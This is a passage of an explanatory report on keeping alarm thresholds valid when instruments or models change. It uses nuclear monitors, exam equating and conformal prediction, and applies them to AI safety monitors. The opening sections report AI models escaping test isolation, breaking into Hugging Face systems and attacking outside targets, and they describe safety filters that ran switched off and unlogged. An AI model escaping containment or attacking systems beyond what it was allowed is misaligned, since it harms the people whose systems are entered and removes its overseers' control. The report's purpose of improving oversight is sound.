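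The incident that prompted Anthropic's review differed in that the test was isolated at first. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that they weren't fully in force during the test. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards.

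AISI also saw models act against real targets in tests it reported in August. ai.rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, counts a total of ten runs and 19 distinct actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber classifiers off, took two. The blog's account mentions no alarm that sounded late or failed to sound because of its threshold.

For Astra, AISI built a simulation of a difficult hacking test with internet access apparently left on by accident. The model could not reach any real system. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. Here the wording changed the model's behaviour, as an influx of sicker patients changes a hospital's alarm count. Staff who had planned to review one run in 250 would have to review about one in eight if somebody removed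 the mention of the internet from the instructions.

### Absent safeguard or invalid threshold?

One way to tell a badly set threshold from a monitor that wasn't running is to ask whether a different threshold would have raised the alarm. A lower threshold would have caught a harmful session that the monitor scored just below the existing threshold, but no threshold could have caught a session that was never scored.

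| Case | Was a monitor scoring the activity? | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reasoning, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's | Yes, in tests | The old detection rate no longer applies |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Absent safeguard, after a false assumption of isolation |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Production safeguards not fully in force (inferred) | Absent safeguard |
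| AISI's tests with live internet access | GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers were off | Absent safeguard for that model |
| Missing reasoning summaries | Only where a summary existed | Lost input, which no threshold can restore |

Of these cases, only Astra has evidence that a monitor's calibration had become invalid, and that evidence comes from tests. None of the break-ins is known to have happened because a working monitor had an outdated threshold. The break-ins more closely resemble a bypass, like the months when Prairie Island had a radiation detector out of service.

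A bypass can also be hard to notice afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped a classifier from blocking dangerous exchanges with about 50,000 contractors. The setting also switched off the log of what the classifier had flagged. Anyone who checked the log would have found no alarms, just as if the classifier had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could run a newer model over them, and according to Webull it found no evidence of misuse.

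## Carrying a threshold over to a new measurement

Engineers can move an alarm threshold from an old measurement to a new one by measuring the same cases both ways, working out how the two sets of readings correspond, and translating the threshold. This is called parallel running, or method comparison in laboratories. Anthropic's second look at its stored transcripts relied on the same idea.

### Two gauges side by side

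Suppose a plant runs an old gauge beside its replacement, and the paired readings follow the line

$$\text{new} = 4 + 0.8 \times \text{old}$$

An old threshold of 50 becomes 44. If every pair lay on the line, the new alarm would sound exactly when the old one did.

Real readings scatter around the line. Suppose the new gauge's do so with a standard deviation of 2. When the old gauge shows 50, the new one will show less than 44 half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations lower, at about 40.7. The lower threshold also causes more alarms in cases where the old gauge would not have triggered one.

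| Old gauge shows | Chance of an alarm with the threshold at 44 | With the threshold at 40.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Under 0.01% | 1% |
| 45 | 2% | 36% |
| 48 | 21% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |

The number of false alarms per year depends on where the plant normally runs. If hourly readings on the old gauge are normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, the old gauge reads above 50 about once every three and a half years. The new gauge reads above 44 about 1.5 times a year and above 40.7 about 20 times a year. If the scatter is random from one reading to the next, averaging four readings halves it, and a threshold of 42.4 is low enough. But the alarm then has to wait for four readings.

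The fitted line is also uncertain. With 30 pairs from normal operation, its height at an old reading of 50 could be off by about 3 units either way, because 50 is far above most of the data. The pairs also can't show whether the relationship stays linear at higher readings. In addition, an ordinary fit doesn't account for random error in the old gauge. If that error has a standard deviation of 2, the fitted slope is about 0.67 instead of 0.8, and the translated threshold is 41.4 instead of 44. Deming regression, which allows for error in both instruments, corrects this but requires knowing the relative size of the two errors.

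US nuclear plants routinely take paired measurements because their insurers require workers to wear two dosimeters, an electronic one and a badge that has to be processed before anyone can read it. Garry (2024), in *NRC Update on Radiation Protection Activities*, recommends plotting each worker's two doses against each other and investigating the outliers. One criterion is a difference of more than 25% when either dose exceeds 100 millirem. A tighter one is a difference of more than 2.5 times the square root of the badge dose. At 100 millirem both allow a difference of 25 millirem, but at 400 the first allows 100 and the second only 50.

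Some of Garry's outliers come from pairs of readings that didn't measure the same thing. One group shows 50 millirem on the electronic device and 90 on the badge, and Garry suggests that these may be security officers who patrolled without the electronic device. He also warns that the badge can be wrong. In his example, a worker receives 23 millirem and the badge picks up another 45 from natural background, for a total of 68. The processor subtracts 59, the background on a control badge stored elsewhere. That leaves 9, below the recording limit of about 10, so the worker's official dose is zero. If a plant calibrated a new device against badges like this one, it would carry the error over to the device.

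His charts are good evidence that paired readings expose discrepancies. They don't test whether a translated alarm threshold sounds on time.

### A source in a fixed position

No plant will release radioactive gas to compare two stack monitors. Engineers link such monitors through a common reference instead.

The link begins with the manufacturer, which exposes a detector to gas of known concentration, usually xenon-133 for detectors that measure gamma rays. This is the primary calibration. EPRI's *Vendor Information that Supports Nuclear Power Plant Radiation Monitoring Systems* (2025) describes what follows. The manufacturer places a small solid source at the calibrated detector, records the reading, and aligns later detectors so that they give the same one. It then measures the sources it will send to customers, known as transfer sources. At each later calibration, plant staff put their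 source in the same position and compare the reading with

$$R(t) = R_0 \cdot 2^{-t/T}$$

where $R_0$ is the original reading, $t$ the time since then and $T$ the half-life of the source. If the two agree, the gas calibration still applies, although nobody at the plant has handled any gas.

Staff need to know only that the source's position hasn't changed, not how much of its radiation reaches the detector. For a small detector 5 cm from a point source, moving the source 5 mm farther away lowers the reading by 17%. A technician who adjusted the monitor to compensate would leave it reading 21% high. At 50 cm, the same 5 mm shift changes the reading by only 2%. EPRI therefore recommends fixing the source in place with a labeled jig and including pictures of the setup in the procedure.

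The containment monitors read 46 to 128% high because this link was missing. Staff had measured the transfer source with a small instrument and then tried to get the same dose rate on the much larger monitor at the same distance. The two readings were not comparable because the source could not irradiate the monitor's whole volume. The plant restored the link with what was in effect a new primary calibration. It exposed several spare detectors to a uniform field of known strength, then recorded how they responded to the transfer source in a repeatable position.

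Replacing a detector can also make the expected count from the source out of date. Suppose the new detector is 20% more sensitive and has the right conversion factor, but staff still expect the old count. They will conclude that the monitor reads 20% high and turn it down, leaving it 17% low. When staff replace the source, EPRI advises them to use one with identical geometry, including the same backing and covering. Without a suitable match, they may need another primary calibration. This is expert advice based on past errors and regulatory documents, and EPRI doesn't report a trial of it.

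Even a perfect transfer check has limits. The check usually uses caesium-137, but an accident releases a changing mixture of gases. Some detectors are 10 to 30 times as sensitive to high-energy gamma rays as to those of xenon-133, according to Garry. Two detector models can therefore give the same reading for the caesium source but different readings in an accident. The reference is also uncertain. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that in the weak fields used to test some radiation alarms, the result may depend on which detector the laboratory uses to set the field.

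### Shared questions and older models

Examiners face a similar problem when they write a new paper each year and want the pass mark to represent the same level of ability. One solution is to give both years' candidates some of the same questions, which don't count towards the mark.

Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60 on the main paper and 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, and this year's candidates average 54 and 12. The two groups did equally well on the shared questions, so the new paper is probably 6 marks harder, and a pass mark of 60 becomes 54. This works only if the shared questions are as hard as before. If they leak, this year's candidates might average 14 on them without being any more able. If each extra mark on the shared questions normally goes with 3 more on the main paper, the examiners will estimate that this year's candidates would have averaged 66 on last year's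 paper, conclude that the new one is 12 marks harder, and lower the pass mark to 48.

When a developer revises a test suite for AI models, it can rerun older models on the new version, as METR did after its January 2026 revision. Because both versions are run on the same models, the developer can fit a line through the models' old and new scores and use it to translate an alert score, as with the two gauges. It has to run the same model versions in the same harness, and older models may no longer be available.

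A larger problem is that the developer needs the threshold for models stronger than any it can rerun. If the older models scored between 20 and 60 on the old suite and the alert score was 80, the developer has to extend the line beyond its data to translate the threshold. The relationship between old and new scores may also differ for newer models, for instance if their training data included some of the old questions. Rerunning a few of the strongest available models helps more than rerunning many weak ones.

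### Fresh harmless cases

Engineers often set a classifier's threshold to meet a target for false alarms, and they can reset it for a new version without the old scores. They freeze the new version, score a fresh set of cases known to be harmless, and set the threshold at a score that few of those cases reach.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested this on programs that score emails for phishing and spam. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets limits by ranking a new case among earlier ones. Each program scored 2,000 legitimate emails. For a new email with score $s$, the method calculates

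$$p = \frac{1 + k}{2{,}001}$$

where $k$ is the number of legitimate emails that scored $s$ or higher. With a target of 1%, the alarm sounds if $p$ is at most 0.01, which means that no more than 19 of the 2,000 scored as high. If new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000, the chance that one sets off the alarm is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The comparison was with a threshold tuned in the ordinary way on a separate sample.

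| Program | False-positive rate, tuned threshold | After the reset | Unwanted emails caught, tuned threshold | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

All three met the 1% target, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the unwanted emails. It gave only ten different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps. Averaging three runs produced 105 different scores, and GPT-4o then caught 73.2% of the unwanted emails with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These are older models, but the ranking works the same way for newer ones. Bista and colleagues advise resetting the threshold again after any change to the model or its instructions, and rejecting a program that misses too much at the target rate.

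#### How many cases are enough?

A monitor that handles a million sessions a day needs a far lower rate than 1%. If $n$ harmless cases produce no false alarms, the highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero false alarms in 3,000 cases therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the false alarm rate. That could still mean 1,000 false alarms a day, five times as many as the reviewers in the earlier example could handle. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% takes about 15,000 cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm among 3,000 cases raises the upper bound to 0.16%.

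None of this measures how many cases a monitor misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would also have no false alarms in 3,000 cases. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives a similar bound for detectors of unsafe text and states the same limitation. A test on a few harmful examples gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a monitor catches 45 out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

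The "harmless" sample may also contain harmful cases that nobody noticed. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 are harmful and have the highest scores. With a target of 0.1%, the ranking method puts the threshold at the third-highest score, so the alarm would miss most harmful cases like these 15. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) similarly reports from experiments that contamination often pushes the false-positive rate well below its target and weakens detection, so a result that looks too good is a reason to check the highest-scoring cases by hand.

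### When the mix of cases changes

The guarantee also weakens when new harmless cases differ from the calibration sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on 801 from another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. The rate was 1.1% with a threshold calibrated on the matching collection. Claude's rate stayed below 1% when its threshold was calibrated on either collection and tested on the other.

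Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for such a shift by counting some calibration cases more heavily than others. Suppose a monitor's calibration sample has 900 short sessions and 100 long ones, and 9 of the short and 10 of the long exceed the threshold. The overall rate is 1.9%. Later, half of all sessions are long. Each short session in the sample then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each long one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted rate is

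$$\frac{9 \times 0.56 + 10 \times 5}{900 \times 0.56 + 100 \times 5} \approx 5.5\%$$

Engineers can now raise the threshold until the weighted rate is acceptable, without collecting a new labelled sample. But weighting makes the estimate less precise. 100 sessions now carry half the weight, so the sample is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases.

The method assumes that the same input still gets the same score. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) formally states this condition, which allows only the mix of inputs to change. The method therefore suits an influx of sicker patients better than a retrained model. After retraining, engineers have to run the new model on the calibration cases before weighting them. The Scottish scanner upgrade falls between these two cases. The AI program would still give a stored image the same score, but if the upgrade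 altered every image, too few of the old images, if any, would resemble the new ones for weighting to work.

Engineers often have to estimate the weights, and the method most often goes wrong at this step. One approach is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a case a probability $p$ of being new, that case's weight is $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error in $p$ can make one case outweigh hundreds of others. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that errors in the weights can grow without limit where old cases are rare.

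*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) proposes capping the weights and setting a slightly higher target to offset the bias that capping introduces. Wang and Goel tested this on wildlife camera photographs, calibrating at 20 locations and testing at 20 others. For each photograph, the method listed possible species, and the lists were meant to include the right one 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, the unweighted version fell well short of 80% on average. The weighted version averaged close to 80%, and the capped version stayed closest to 80% from trial to trial. With much looser caps, the lists again fell short.

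This is fair evidence that weighting can help, but it concerns lists of species, not alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) applies weighting to anomaly alarms and shows one scenario in which it brought the share of false alarms among all alarms back under control. Weighting requires every kind of new case to have had some chance of appearing in the old sample. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes image tests in which this barely held because the old and new data hardly overlapped, and the reported error was 21 to 87% too low. At 87%, a true error rate of 10% would be reported as 1.3%.

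Another approach is to adjust the threshold a little after each result. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts upper limits for what AI agents will cost to run. A limit set on short conversations was meant to hold 90% of the time, but it held 98.8% of the time on long ones, so the system was rejecting work needlessly. Adjusting the limit after each result brought the figure back to 90.0%. This works for costs because the true cost is known soon after each job. People rarely find out what a safety monitor has missed, so they can't correct its threshold this way.

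Frequent resets also raise the chance that at least one calibration is invalid. If each of 20 independent recalibrations has a 95% chance of being valid, the chance that all are valid is only 36%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) deals with this by dividing one allowance for error among all the attempts, and requires a new calibration and check before each change goes live. In its test on a question-answering system, the monitor raised an alarm for every harmful change and no harmless ones. The paper describes its guarantee as deliberately narrow.

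### When nothing overlaps

If the old instrument has already failed, no reference source fits the new one, and nobody kept earlier cases, the threshold can't be converted. Staff can still limit how long anyone relies on it.

They first have to know which thresholds are affected. A register lists each threshold together with the measurement chain for which somebody set it. The entries might look like this:

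| | Stack monitor | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,000 units | Score of 0.8 |
| Valid for | This detector, position and conversion factor | These versions of the monitor and model, these instructions, this session length |
| Used for | Control-room alarm, emergency class, vent closure | Review queue, automatic pause |
| Last full test | Date and result | Date and result |

If any item in the second row changes, the threshold lapses until somebody confirms or replaces it. EPRI similarly recommends keeping conversion factors in one master database and routinely comparing the values in use against it. Waterford's comparison of its copies shows that such checks can catch mistakes, though EPRI doesn't estimate how many they would prevent.

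A workaround also needs an expiry date that triggers an action automatically. If the lowered pump shutoff at Taum Sauk had had a 60-day limit, it would have expired on 6 December 2005, eight days before the dam failed. To renew it, managers would have had to look at the display's error again, and the rule could have required them to stop filling the reservoir until they did. The case for expiry dates is plausible, but it rests on reasoning like this and not on a measured effect.

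Staff should then test the whole chain, from the sensor to the person who acts. For an AI monitor, they should send staged harmful sessions through the live system by the same route as real ones and check that an alarm reaches a reviewer. A staged request through the contractors' accounts could have revealed that Anthropic's filter was off. Physical alarms are harder to test completely. For containment monitors, technicians check one radiation level, between 1 and 10 roentgens an hour, and test the higher ranges electrically. The monitors have to work up to at least a million roentgens an hour, but the manufacturer tests each detector only up to 1,000. Above that, the plant relies on tests of the same model.

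Until a test is possible, staff can set the threshold for the worst plausible error. If a replacement for the stack monitor might read anywhere from 40% low to 20% high, a threshold of 600 guarantees an alarm by the time the true value reaches 1,000, though it may sound as early as 500. An early alarm is acceptable when it only stops a pump or sends a session to a second reviewer, and AI developers accept similar caution when they apply safeguards to a model they cannot clear. For a general emergency, an early alarm could cause a needless evacuation, so it is better to treat the monitor as out of service and send a team to measure at the site boundary. If nobody can put a limit on the error, no threshold is low enough, and the plant has to find another measurement or stop the process.
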